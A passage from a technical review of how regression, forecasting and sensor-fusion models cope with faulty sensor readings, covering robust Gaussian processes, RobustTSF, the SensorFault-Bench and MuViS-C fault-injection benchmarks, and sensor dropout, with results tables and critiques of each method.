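A simpler approach is to screen the data with an anomaly detector, delete the suspicious samples and train an ordinary classifier on the rest. Xie and colleagues tried this with the same nearest-neighbour distances. On the failed microphone, screening raised the SVM's accuracy from 59.6% to 76.5%, about four-fifths of the joint method's gain. On microphone 3, screening lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 56.5%, but the SVM's score there has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance.

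Their text describes screening as poor on both microphones 3 and 4, which does not match these figures. They explain that a detector that ignores the class boundary fails to remove corrupted samples near that boundary, where they do the most damage. This could have happened on microphone 3, but on microphone 4 it can account for only the last 3.6 points. They also scaled the screening errors by the share of samples that survived the screen, which makes the comparison less direct.

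With all four microphones together, screening was no better than the plain SVM. This may be because the detector has to delete a whole segment even if only one microphone was bad, which discards good readings from the other three. Hubert and colleagues' cellwise method avoids this waste.

### Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression estimates a curve from training targets at similar inputs and gives the uncertainty of the estimate. The standard version assumes Gaussian noise, which makes it as vulnerable to bad targets as least squares is.

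Suppose the neighbouring readings put the temperature at 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the sensor's noise also has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. Because the two are equal, the process gives the neighbours and the new reading equal weight. If the sensor is stuck at 122 °C, the estimate is 71 °C.

The oldest remedy is to assume *heavy-tailed* noise, in which large errors are less improbable. With Student-t noise, the penalty for an error $e$ changes from $e^2/2\sigma^2$ to

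$$\frac{\nu+1}{2}\,\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)$$

where a smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails. With $\nu = 4$, the penalty for missing the stuck reading by 102 degrees falls from about 130,000 to 28, so the curve gains little by moving towards it. The drawback is that the estimate no longer has an exact formula, and approximating it takes longer.

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2024), in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, keep the exact formula. They replace the noise variance of each reading $y_i$ with

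$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{(y_i-m_i)^2}{c^2}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the value expected before seeing any data, and they add a small correction to the target. With $m_i = 20$ and $c = 4$, the stuck reading's variance rises from 0.04 to 26, and the estimate is 20.2 °C.

The results depend heavily on $c$. Altamirano and colleagues recommend setting it to the 95th percentile of the distances $|y_i - m_i|$, which assumes that at most 5% of the readings are outliers. If 10% of the readings are stuck at 122, that percentile is 102. The variance of a stuck reading then only doubles, and a single stuck reading moves the estimate to 54 °C.

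The experiments tested the method with 10% outliers, twice the share that its rule allows for. "Focused" outliers form a cluster, "one-sided" ones are all too low, and "two-sided" ones may be too high or too low. The mixture model assumes that each reading comes from one of several noise distributions. The table gives the mean absolute error on clean test data.

| Data | Outliers | Standard | Student-t | Mixture | Down-weighting |
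|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated curve | None | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| | Focused | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| | One-sided | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| | Two-sided | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Boston house prices | None | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| | Focused | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| | One-sided | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | Two-sided | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

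Down-weighting did not reduce accuracy on clean data, either here or on two other datasets. The mixture model was much less accurate on clean data. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, its error without outliers was 0.61, compared with 0.03 for the standard process. This was higher than its error with outliers, so the fitting procedure probably went wrong. None of the methods came close to removing the effect of the one-sided outliers. On the simulated curve, even the better two had about seven times the error obtained with clean data.

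Down-weighting also depends on a good guess for $m_i$. Altamirano and colleagues applied it to the Dow Jones index on 17 April 2013, when prices briefly crashed after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. They set $m_i$ to the day's average. The method gave the crash almost no weight, but it also reduced the weight of ordinary prices before 10 a.m., which were far from the average. A temperature model with a constant $m_i$ would likewise reduce the weight of accurate readings from a heat wave.

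Majal and Chughtai (2026), in *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling*, compare each reading with the current fitted curve instead. They divide the noise variance by a precision multiplier, which is 1 for an ordinary reading and usually much smaller for an outlier. The algorithm alternates between fitting the curve and updating the multipliers. For a clear outlier, the new multiplier is

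$$\frac{1.5}{b + R_i/2}$$

where $R_i$ is roughly the squared error in units of the noise variance, and $b$ is a parameter that starts at 20 and that the algorithm also learns. In the thermometer example, the first fit gives 71 °C, so the stuck reading is 51 degrees away and $R_i$ is about 65,000. Its multiplier drops to 0.00005, and the next estimate is within 0.01 °C of 20.

Majal and Chughtai corrupted each training target independently, with a probability between 0 and 80%, and trained on 100 points. On simulated data with one-sided outliers, their method had a lower error at most contamination levels than every other model except a reference model that knew which targets were bad. It also clearly beat the others on air quality data with mostly high outliers, but with symmetric outliers it was about as good as the other robust methods. They published these errors as graphs without numbers,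 so it is hard to say exactly how much worse the method does on clean data.

The increase in computing time is clearer. With 1,000 training points, the median time was 15 seconds for a standard fit, 63 for down-weighting, 124 for Student-t noise, 336 for the precision multipliers and 963 for the mixture model.

Trimming also works with Gaussian processes. The algorithm in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression Based on Iterative Trimming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2020) fits a standard process, then repeatedly keeps the readings closest to the curve and refits until it uses only half the data. It then brings back every reading within 2.24 standard deviations of the curve and fits once more. The table gives the errors as multiples of the standard process's error on 100 clean readings. In the contaminated data, 15% of the readings are outliers, centred 20 noise standard deviations above the true curve.

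| Data | Standard | Student-t | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean readings | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 readings, 15% outliers | 11 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 500 clean readings | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 500 readings, 15% outliers | 9.9 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

Increasing the data from 100 readings to 500 barely reduced the standard process's error, because most of that error was bias. Trimming removed nearly all of the bias, but it raised the error on clean data by 30% with 100 readings and by only 10% with 500.

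Li and colleagues corrupted only the targets, as did Majal and Chughtai. Their results apply to a faulty heat meter in the building example, but not to a faulty outdoor thermometer, whose readings are the model's inputs.

### Forecasting from a contaminated series

Faulty inputs and faulty targets are harder to separate in forecasting, because the model predicts a series from its own past. If it uses the last 16 readings to predict the next one, a single bad reading is the target in one training example and an input in the next 16.

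Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, studied where in the input a fault does the most harm. They corrupted 20% of the readings in different parts of the input window in road traffic series. Replacing readings with a constant raised the error from 0.194 to 0.204 when the fault was at the start of the window, and to 0.251 when it was at the end, next to the target.

RobustTSF therefore discards examples with a suspicious reading near the target. It first draws a trend line $s$ through the series $z$ by minimizing

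$$\sum_t |z_t - s_t| + 0.3\sum_t |s_{t-1} - 2s_t + s_{t+1}|$$

The first sum keeps the trend close to the readings, and the second penalizes bends in the trend. If the readings nearest the target differ too much from the trend, the example is excluded from training. The network trains on the remaining examples with absolute error as its loss.

Cheng and colleagues prove that absolute error is robust to bad targets. If the true target is $y$ and the faulty one is $y'$, then $|f-y| + |f-y'|$ is the same for every forecast $f$ between them, so a minority of faulty targets doesn't change which forecast is best. But the sum grows once $f$ leaves that interval, and with noisy data some bias remains, as it did for the median in the room example.

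They then corrupted 30% of the training readings at random, by adding an offset or excess noise or by replacing the reading with a fixed value. The table gives the mean absolute error on the traffic data, which they had rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Training method | No added faults | Offset | Fixed value | Excess noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.196 | 0.233 | 0.446 | 0.292 |
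| Absolute error | 0.194 | 0.231 | 0.295 | 0.233 |
| Detect, replace, retrain | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.280 | 0.218 |
| Replace during training | 0.206 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| RobustTSF | 0.185 | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.202 |

Changing only the loss, to absolute error, removed much of the damage from fixed values and excess noise. The two screening methods that replace suspicious readings sometimes did better than this and sometimes did not. In the fixed-value test, replacement during training beat RobustTSF. But these results come from the best of 30 passes through the data, chosen by the error on the clean test set, and someone with only faulty data can't make that choice. After the last pass, RobustTSF had the lower error, at 0.250 compared with 0.285 for replacement.

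RobustTSF also performed best when no faults were added. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to anomalies already present in sensor data. That is plausible here because the traffic series come from PeMS, the California system in which many loop detectors don't work.

A more recent method, described in *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025), filters noise and faults separately. Its networks predict at least 24 readings ahead, so they forecast most readings many times from different starting points. If the errors of these forecasts vary widely, the training procedure treats the reading as noise and leaves it out of the loss. To find anomalies such as sensor malfunctions, it subtracts the error of a small linear model from the network's error and leaves out the readings with the lowest result. This assumes that a reading is probably an anomaly if even the small model can't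 predict it, and that the network still has to learn the readings that only it predicts badly. The small model could also fail to predict a real heat wave, but the selection changes during training, so the network may train on those readings later.

This procedure lowered the error in all 192 comparisons, which covered six networks and eight datasets. The mean squared error fell by 37.4% for Informer, an older network that overfits easily, and by 6.5% for the newer iTransformer. The main tests added no faults to the datasets, so they don't show how many of the omitted readings came from broken sensors.

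### Isolated outliers and long runs

Most of these experiments corrupt each reading independently, and several of the methods rely on bad readings being isolated. In the field, however, a Berkeley mote that stuck for a day could produce 2,880 bad readings in a row.

The nearest-neighbour distances in the joint method can be misleading when a sensor is stuck, because it produces identical samples. If enough of them land in both groups, their distances are zero, and they look like the most typical samples in the record. Xie and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on microphone 2, where the anomalies came in bursts. Their method identified anomalies with 63.4% accuracy there, compared with 88.1% on the failed microphone. They left clustered anomalies to future work.

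Trimmed Gaussian processes have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that their worst results came from regions where outliers happened to dominate, mostly near the ends of the curve. When time is the input, a long fault always creates such a region, even if it makes up only a small share of the record.

The trend line in RobustTSF can also follow a run of faults. Take a flat series with one spike of height $h$. A trend that follows the spike has a loss of $0.3 \times 4h = 1.2h$, while a flat trend has a loss of $h$, so minimizing the loss keeps the trend flat and the spike stands out. If two consecutive readings are too high by $h$, a trend that follows them still has a loss of $1.2h$, but a flat trend has a loss of $2h$. The trend then passes through both readings, and neither looks suspicious.

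Cheng and colleagues ran one test with longer faults, on electricity data. Each reading after a good one had a 30% chance of being faulty. After a faulty reading, the fault continued at nearly the same value with probability $\phi$. Raising $\phi$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lengthens the average run of faulty readings from 1.1 to 10, but it also raises the share of faulty readings from 25% to 75%, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of run length.

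| Training method | $\phi$ = 0.1 | $\phi$ = 0.5 | $\phi$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.206 | 0.253 | 0.479 |
| Absolute error | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.206 |
| RobustTSF | 0.179 | 0.185 | 0.198 |

RobustTSF's lead over plain absolute error shrank from 0.022 to 0.008, as expected if its filter misses runs of faulty readings. More surprisingly, absolute error still worked when three-quarters of the record was faulty, well beyond the median's breakdown point. This is probably because a good reading was still followed by another good one 70% of the time, whatever the value of $\phi$, so most targets were correct among the examples that resemble the clean test data.

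Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, compared RobustTSF with their own method on both kinds of contamination. Their method adds artificial disturbances to the series during training. Some end before the forecast period and leave the target unchanged, while others continue into it and change the target. A penalty trains the network to change its internal representation only as much as the target changes. The table gives the mean absolute error on clean traffic data after training on contaminated data.

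| Contamination of the training data | RobustTSF | Ekstrand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| Isolated excess noise, 30% of readings | 0.196 | 0.354 |
| Isolated fixed values, 30% of readings | 0.235 | 0.298 |
| Continuous disturbance, inputs only | 0.203 | 0.163 |
| Continuous disturbance, inputs and target | 0.215 | 0.182 |

Their method was more accurate after continuous disturbances, which resemble the ones it trains on, but isolated excess noise more than doubled its error. A good result on one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other. The continuous disturbances were also short compared with the faults of broken sensors, since each training example covered only 17 readings. They rose and then faded, a shape that Ekstrand and colleagues had fitted to cash withdrawals.

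A forecast of cash withdrawals should follow a surge that continues, because the demand is real. But if the disturbance comes from a stuck thermometer, a network trained in this way would learn to predict more stuck readings.

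## Experiments with faults injected while the model is in use

A sensor can also break after a model has learned from good data. Researchers study this case with *fault injection*, in which they add a simulated fault to recorded inputs, run the fitted model on them, and compare its error with its error on the original inputs. They leave the recorded target values unchanged, so any increase in error comes from the fault.

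### Eight faults and seven forecasters

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues present SensorFault-Bench, a set of tests that inject sensor faults while forecasting models are in use. It uses four datasets of hourly readings, and each model forecasts from the last 96 hours.

| Dataset | Input channels | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality at a Beijing station | 12 | Fine particles, next 6 hours |
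| One wind turbine | 65 | Power, next 6 hours |
| Electricity transformer | 7 | All 7 channels, next 96 hours |
| San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | Occupancy at all 862 sensors, next 96 hours |

Each of the eight faults has a severity between 0 and 1. The next table gives their size at full severity, in standard deviations of the channel where a unit applies. The benchmark's "drift" is a constant error, so the table lists it as an offset.

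| Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|
| Offset | Adds 0.75 to every reading |
| Attenuation | Shrinks each reading's distance from the mean to a quarter |
| Excess noise | Adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Adds 7.5 to one reading |
| Time stretching | Half the window runs at a fifth of normal speed |
| Time compression | Half the window runs at ten times normal speed |
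| Stuck-at | One reading repeats for almost the whole window |
| Missing data | All channels repeat their last value for about half the window |

For every fault except missing data, the number of affected channels also grows with severity, from one channel to half of them. At severity 0.5, for example, excess noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and affects 3 of the 11 continuous channels in the air quality data.

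Windmann and colleagues report three measures. The *clean error* is the mean squared error on unaltered inputs. For the *fault-time error*, they average the squared error over randomly drawn severities for each of the eight faults and take the largest average. The model's *degradation* is the fault-time error divided by the clean error.

### When the best model on clean data is the wrong choice

The freeway results show that one measure isn't enough. PatchTST is a transformer (a type of neural network) that reads a time series in short segments. Chronos-2 is a large pretrained model that forecasts a dataset without training on it. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the previous day's values.

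| Forecaster | Clean error | Degradation | Fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.68 | 0.759 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 0.575 | 1.27 | 0.728 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.91 | 1.150 |
| TSMixer (simple layered network) | 0.631 | 1.29 | 0.814 |
| DLinear (linear model) | 0.684 | 1.18 | 0.806 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.726 | 1.28 | 0.932 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.21 | 1.537 |

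PatchTST had the lowest error on clean data but the second-largest degradation, after Chronos-2. ModernTCN and Chronos-2 had similar errors on clean data, but with a fault Chronos-2's error was 58% higher. Degradation can also mislead, as with the seasonal naive forecast, which degraded little because it was already inaccurate without a fault.

PatchTST's large degradation doesn't make it a bad choice for this dataset. Missing data was the worst fault for both PatchTST and ModernTCN. If such gaps are present a fraction $q$ of the time, the expected errors are equal when

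$$0.453(1-q) + 0.759q = 0.575(1-q) + 0.728q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.8$. ModernTCN is therefore better only if gaps affect about 80% of forecasts. On the wind turbine data the clean ranking misleads more seriously. ModernTCN had the lowest clean error there, at 0.336 compared with 0.346 for GRU, but its fault-time error was 0.397 compared with 0.368. GRU has the lower expected error if excess noise is present more than about a quarter of the time.

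These reversals also depend on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, which lowered the average severity from a half to a third, PatchTST had the lowest error under faults on the freeway data, and ModernTCN had the lowest on the turbine data, by 0.001. Each model also had the lowest error on clean data from the same dataset.

Two versions of the same model can also have similar clean error but degrade by different amounts under faults. The team trained PatchTST three times on the air quality data with different random seeds. Its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but its degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. For the seed with a degradation of 3.46, they compared the 14 settings whose validation error was within 3% of the best. Four, all large networks with a high learning rate, were most sensitive to spikes and had an average degradation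 of 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33. The linear theory of sensor loss predicts this kind of result.

A stuck sensor was the worst fault for Chronos-2 on the freeway and transformer data. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has difficulty distinguishing a stuck sensor from a steady process, but they did not test this explanation.

### Four attempts to make forecasters robust

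*Adversarial training* looks for the small input errors that do the most harm and trains the model on them. For a window $x$ with target $y$, it searches for the errors $\delta$ that solve

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \big(f(x+\delta) - y\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the model and $\epsilon$ limits the error in each reading. The search takes several steps in the direction that raises the model's error fastest and cuts $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds the limit, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). In a linear model with weights $b_i$, the worst errors shift the prediction by $\epsilon\sum|b_i|$, so this training favours small weights, much as ridge regression does. With the weights of 5 and −5 from the thermometer mast, errors of only 0.1 in opposite directions shift the prediction by 1.

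*Fault augmentation* adds simulated sensor faults to the training inputs. To see whether the benefit extends to faults the model was not trained on, Windmann and colleagues trained on seven types that are related to the test faults but not among them, including gradual drift, amplification, saturation and short gaps in transmission.

The *adaptive robust loss* changes the penalty for large errors during training. *Reversible instance normalization* (RevIN) rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation in the current window, then reverses the rescaling on the forecast.

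The next table shows how each method changed degradation, averaged over the forecasters it applies to. The ranges cover three training runs, and negative values are improvements.

| Method | Air quality | Wind turbine | Transformer | Freeways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
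| Adaptive robust loss | −0.03 to +0.36 | +0.02 to +0.14 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 |
| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |

Adversarial training helped on the air quality and turbine data, where faults that alter the values did the most damage. On the freeway data, where stuck and missing readings did more damage, it slightly raised degradation (fault-time error relative to clean error). In two of the three freeway runs, the models became more accurate both with and without faults, but degradation rose because the clean error fell by more (0.020) than the average fault-time error (0.016).

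Fault augmentation gave a small but consistent improvement on the freeway data. This may be because the transmission gaps used in training resemble the missing-data test, since both repeat the last value. PatchTST improved most in the main run. Its error during faults fell from 0.759 to 0.681, below ModernTCN's, while its error on clean data barely changed.

The adaptive robust loss raised the average clean error on every dataset in every run and did not reliably reduce degradation. This is unsurprising because robust losses are designed for faults in the training data.

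RevIN lowered clean error on the transformer and freeway data, by about 0.05 on average, but raised degradation everywhere. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let a window have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The network receives $(r_t-m)/s$, and the method converts the network's output $z$ back to $sz+m$. If the sensor has an offset $b$ throughout the window, the mean becomes $m+b$, and the network receives

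$$\frac{(r_t+b)-(m+b)}{s} = \frac{r_t-m}{s}$$

The fault doesn't change the network's input, and the forecast becomes $sz+m+b$. A thermometer that reads 1.5 °C too high therefore makes the temperature forecast exactly 1.5 °C too high, and the network can't use other sensors to correct it. On clean data, the same property helps the forecast follow real changes in level.

PatchTST has a similar normalization built in, which may explain much of its degradation on the freeway data. When Windmann and colleagues added RevIN to ModernTCN and TSMixer, the two models' degradation rose to 1.60 and 1.64, close to PatchTST's 1.68.

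Combining several models into an ensemble was the most dependable way to reduce clean error. It lowered the average on all four datasets in all three runs, but its effect on degradation was inconsistent.

### Virtual sensors with one broken input

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt and colleagues tested virtual sensors on MuViS-C, their benchmark of nine datasets. The models estimate two kinds of particulate pollution, a battery's charge, heart rate from a wristband, a chemical concentration, tire temperature, and a race car's sideways velocity in three sets of recordings.

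Each test injects one of ten faults into one input channel, at one of 20 levels of severity. Offsets and excess noise reach 3 standard deviations, and a stuck sensor repeats one of 20 values from 0.15 to 3 standard deviations above its mean. Degradation here is the root mean squared error (RMSE), averaged over all faults, channels and severities, divided by the RMSE without faults. It is not comparable with the SensorFault-Bench ratio, which uses squared errors and only the worst fault.

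The table gives geometric means over the nine datasets. A model that was best on every dataset would score 1.00 in the two error columns. The last three rows are specially trained versions of the transformer.

| Model | Clean error | Degradation | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 2.11 | 1.40 |
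| PatchTSMixer (simple layered network) | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent network) | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| Transformer | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Transformer, pretraining on faults | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.32 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data but degraded most with faults injected. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, degraded least among the models without special training. One likely reason is that a tree only compares readings with fixed thresholds, such as 25 °C. Once a faulty reading is above the highest threshold, a larger error doesn't change the output. Brandt and colleagues attribute the result to the design of tree models in general and did not test the threshold explanation.

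Adversarial training reduced the transformer's degradation from 1.72 to 1.25, the lowest figure in the table. But it also raised the error on clean data by a third, so the error under faults fell by only about 3%. The comparison may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because Brandt and colleagues chose its settings using validation data with some of the same fault types.

The ranking also varied between datasets. For heart rate, faults more than doubled ModernTCN's error, from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, but it remained far below XGBoost's, which rose from 9.5 to 12.4. For tire temperature, faults raised ModernTCN's error from 2.4 to 11.4, which is worse than always predicting the mean, while XGBoost's rose only from 3.7 to 4.4.

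Averages can hide total failures. On the tire data, XGBoost did worse than predicting the mean for at least one channel and fault at the lowest severity tested. An offset of 0.15 standard deviations is unlikely to cause this, but a sensor stuck that far above its mean could. A stuck sensor gives no information whatever value it repeats, so a low-severity fault isn't necessarily mild.

### Is excess noise worse than an offset?

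Averaged over the nine models, the ten faults in MuViS-C raised the error by very different amounts.

| Fault | Degradation |
|---|---|
| Stuck-at ("hard fault") | 1.92 |
| Offset | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | 1.55 |
| Excess noise | 1.55 |
| Scaling | 1.46 |
| Non-linear drift | 1.45 |
| Time-varying scaling | 1.29 |
| Outliers | 1.19 |
| Constant trimming | 1.13 |
| Variable trimming | 1.07 |

Trimming, a form of saturation, did little harm because it changes only readings beyond a limit, and at low severity few readings are that extreme. The constant form replaces those readings with the limit, while the variable form preserves more information by shrinking the excess to 40% of its original size.

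SensorFault-Bench ranks the faults in a different order. On the air quality and turbine data, excess noise was the worst fault for four of the seven forecasters on each dataset, which seems to contradict the idea that noise is the harmless kind of error.

But this is excess noise, which is larger than the noise of a working sensor. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C over the record, the added noise reaches 2 °C, ten times the ordinary 0.2 °C. The result therefore gives no reason to worry about normal measurement noise.

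The benchmark also gives noise a larger maximum than offsets, 1 standard deviation compared with 0.75. The simplest forecaster, the naive forecast, copies the latest particle reading on the air quality data, so any noise in that channel adds its variance directly to the squared error. The expected increase is 0.127, averaged over severities and over the chance that the particle sensor is affected. The measured increase was 0.124, from 0.353 to 0.477. The same calculation for an offset gives $0.75^2 \times 0.127 \approx 0.07$. Noise and offsets of the same size would do about equal harm to this forecast, because it uses one reading and so can't average out noise.

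MuViS-C compares noise and offsets more fairly because it gives them the same typical size at each severity. Offsets did more harm than noise to all six ordinary models. The transformer's degradation, for example, was 2.28 with an offset and 1.84 with noise. Noise did more harm only to the versions with sensor dropout and with pretraining on faults.

The most harmful fault also depends on the task. In the transformer dataset from SensorFault-Bench, stuck or missing data was the worst fault for every forecaster when predicting all seven channels 96 hours ahead. When predicting only the oil temperature, the worst fault for every forecaster was attenuation or excess noise. A ranking of faults by harm is therefore of limited use unless it is for a specific model and task.

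### Removing sensors at random during training

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* uses *sensor dropout*, which keeps a random subset of the sensors for each training example and sets the others to their averages. The model learns to make estimates from whatever sensors are left.

Brandt and colleagues then assumed that a detector had found the broken sensor and that the system had replaced the sensor's readings with their average from the training data. The table compares this case with the undetected faults.

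| Model | Undetected, all ten faults | Undetected, stuck-at only | Detected and replaced by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.28 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| ModernTCN | 2.11 | 3.24 | 2.07 |
| Transformer | 1.72 | 2.53 | 1.72 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.48 | 1.73 | 1.03 |
| Transformer, pretraining on faults | 1.27 | 1.46 | 1.21 |

With sensor dropout during training, the error rose by only 3% when a sensor was lost and replaced, compared with 48% across the undetected faults. Detection and replacement did not help the ordinary transformer on average. They reduced the error caused by a stuck sensor, but for a mild fault such as trimming, discarding the channel is worse than using its slightly wrong readings. A plant may therefore gain little unless it uses both the detector and sensor dropout.

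However, sensor dropout raised the transformer's error on clean data by about 27%. If the ordinary transformer's clean error is set to 1, replacing one sensor raises it to 1.72. With dropout, the error rises only from 1.27 to 1.31. On these averages, dropout reduces overall error if some sensor is out more than about 40% of the time. With 22 sensors that fail independently, at least one is out 40% of the time when each is out only 2.3% of the time.

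The dropout model may lose more accuracy than necessary when all sensors work. Training removes about half of the sensors from each example, while the test removes only one. In the linear theory, the best weights depend on how often sensors are missing, so a lower dropout rate should suit a plant that usually loses one sensor at a time. An operator with a reliable fault detector could also avoid most of the loss by using the ordinary model until the detector raises an alarm, then switching to the dropout model. Brandt and colleagues did not test either option.

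A model whose error rises only slightly when it loses a sensor can still be less accurate than one whose error rises sharply. In heart rate estimation, losing a sensor more than tripled ModernTCN's error, to 8.2 beats per minute. The dropout model's error rose by only 10%, but it reached 13.2 beats per minute.

All of this assumes a detector that is always right. The tests include no false alarms, missed faults or delays.

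### Learning to repair faulty readings

Pretraining on simulated faults, which *From Faults to Features* introduced, aims to do without a detector. Brandt and colleagues train the model in two stages:

1. They take windows of sensor readings and corrupt about 10% of the values. Most corrupted stretches cover a whole channel for the length of the window. A third of the windows get the channel's mean in place of the readings, a third get a random offset of up to 3 standard deviations in either direction, and a third get noise with a standard deviation of 1.
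2. A transformer encodes the corrupted window, and a small network tries to reconstruct the original readings from the encoding. The loss counts only the corrupted values.
3. They discard the reconstruction network, freeze the encoder, and train a new small network to estimate the target from the encoding of clean readings.

The first two steps make up the pretraining. Because a corrupted stretch usually covers the whole window, the model can't fill it in from the same sensor's earlier readings. It has to learn how the sensors relate to each other, such as how wheel speeds and accelerations change together in a turn. Pretraining needs no measurements of the target, which is useful when they are expensive.

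In their tests, the model estimated a race car's sideways velocity, which helps determine how far the car is sliding. They simulated the three faults from pretraining and also a doubled reading, which the model had not trained on. They report much better robustness to both familiar and new faults. They also used the model in place of a physical sensor in the control system of a modified, self-driving Lexus LC 500 on a track. When they simulated sensor failures, a model without this pretraining could cause the car to leave the track, while the pretrained model kept it racing reliably. This is one of the few tests in which the model's errors affected later readings, because the controller acted on the model's estimates.

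The later MuViS-C benchmark reports more mixed results for pretraining. On the three race car datasets, pretraining reduced the transformer's degradation from about 1.9 to between 1.11 and 1.20. It raised the clean error by about a third, but the error under faults was 15 to 25% lower. Pretraining also did very well on the battery data, where it lowered even the clean error. On heart rate, however, the clean error rose from 6.9 to 15.5 beats per minute, and the error under faults was worse than always predicting the mean. The same was true for the chemical plant.

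The poor results may come partly from reusing settings chosen for race cars. Brandt and colleagues adjusted only the length of the corrupted stretches for each dataset. A race car window has 20 readings, while a heart rate window has 512, and the original work warned that longer windows might need other fault types in pretraining. Freezing the encoder could also hurt results, since it may discard details that matter for predicting the target but not for reconstruction.

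### How realistic the simulated faults are

Both benchmarks inject one type of fault at a time, so neither tests combinations such as an offset in one sensor and a stuck reading in another. MuViS-C also breaks only one sensor, which leaves out cases where several sensors fail together. SensorFault-Bench covers some of these cases by breaking several channels at once. When Windmann and colleagues made even mild faults affect half of the channels, average degradation rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the dataset.

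The severities don't come from field records either. MuViS-C's limit of 3 standard deviations follows a common rule for spotting anomalies. SensorFault-Bench takes some of its limits from published fault sizes, but it draws severities uniformly for convenience. Its results did not depend much on the direction of the faults. The same models performed best whether the offsets and spikes were added or subtracted.

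The short duration of the drift is a bigger problem. In MuViS-C, a drift grows from zero to its full size within one window, which lasts one second for race car data at the 20 readings per second used in *From Faults to Features*. A thermometer that drifts over a year looks like it has a constant offset within each window, so the offset test is probably the better guide to slow drift.

The benchmarks also don't measure how often faults occur. In Sharma and colleagues' field records, the share of faulty readings ranged from 0.01% to more than 20%. At the low end, almost any increase in error on clean readings raises the average error by more than robustness to faults lowers it, although a rare failure may still matter if it causes an accident. At the high end, the robust model can easily be the better choice.

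A model that scores well on simulated faults may do worse on real ones, as Sharma and colleagues' fault detectors did. Windmann and colleagues recommend their benchmark for screening models and say that anyone deploying a model should also test it on recorded faults from the same system. Neither benchmark includes such a test.

### Losing a camera or a lidar

In a self-driving car, one failure can remove a much larger part of the input. Many cars combine cameras with *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. A common design converts data from both into a single overhead map of the scene and detects objects on it. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that such systems lose a lot of accuracy when either source is missing or corrupted, and proposes a module that can combine whatever data remains.

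*MambaFusion* (2026) tested the loss of a whole sensor type. The system locates objects in three dimensions, and its training removed sensor types at random with a probability of 15%, much like sensor dropout. The usual score for this task is mean average precision, which rewards finding real objects and penalizes false detections. The system kept 85.2% of its normal score without cameras but only 67.3% without lidar, because lidar provides precise distances.

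The paper concludes that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but the scores don't establish this because they don't show which objects the system missed. Losing a third of the score could mean missing distant signs or nearby pedestrians. The test also assumes that the data disappear completely, which is easier to recognize than a lidar returning wrong distances.

Some detectors can't run at all after losing a sensor. According to *CrossRay3D* (2025), the earlier detector TransFusion fails without lidar because of its two-stage design, and SparseFusion needs both lidar and camera data. Training with missing sensors can't help such detectors, because their structure requires every sensor.

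A camera can also freeze and keep sending the same image, which is the visual version of a stuck-at fault. This is harder to notice than a black screen because the image looks normal. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) studied both faults in robots controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A robot using the model π0.5 completed 2.7% of its tasks when the camera viewing the whole scene was frozen, and none when the camera on its wrist was frozen.

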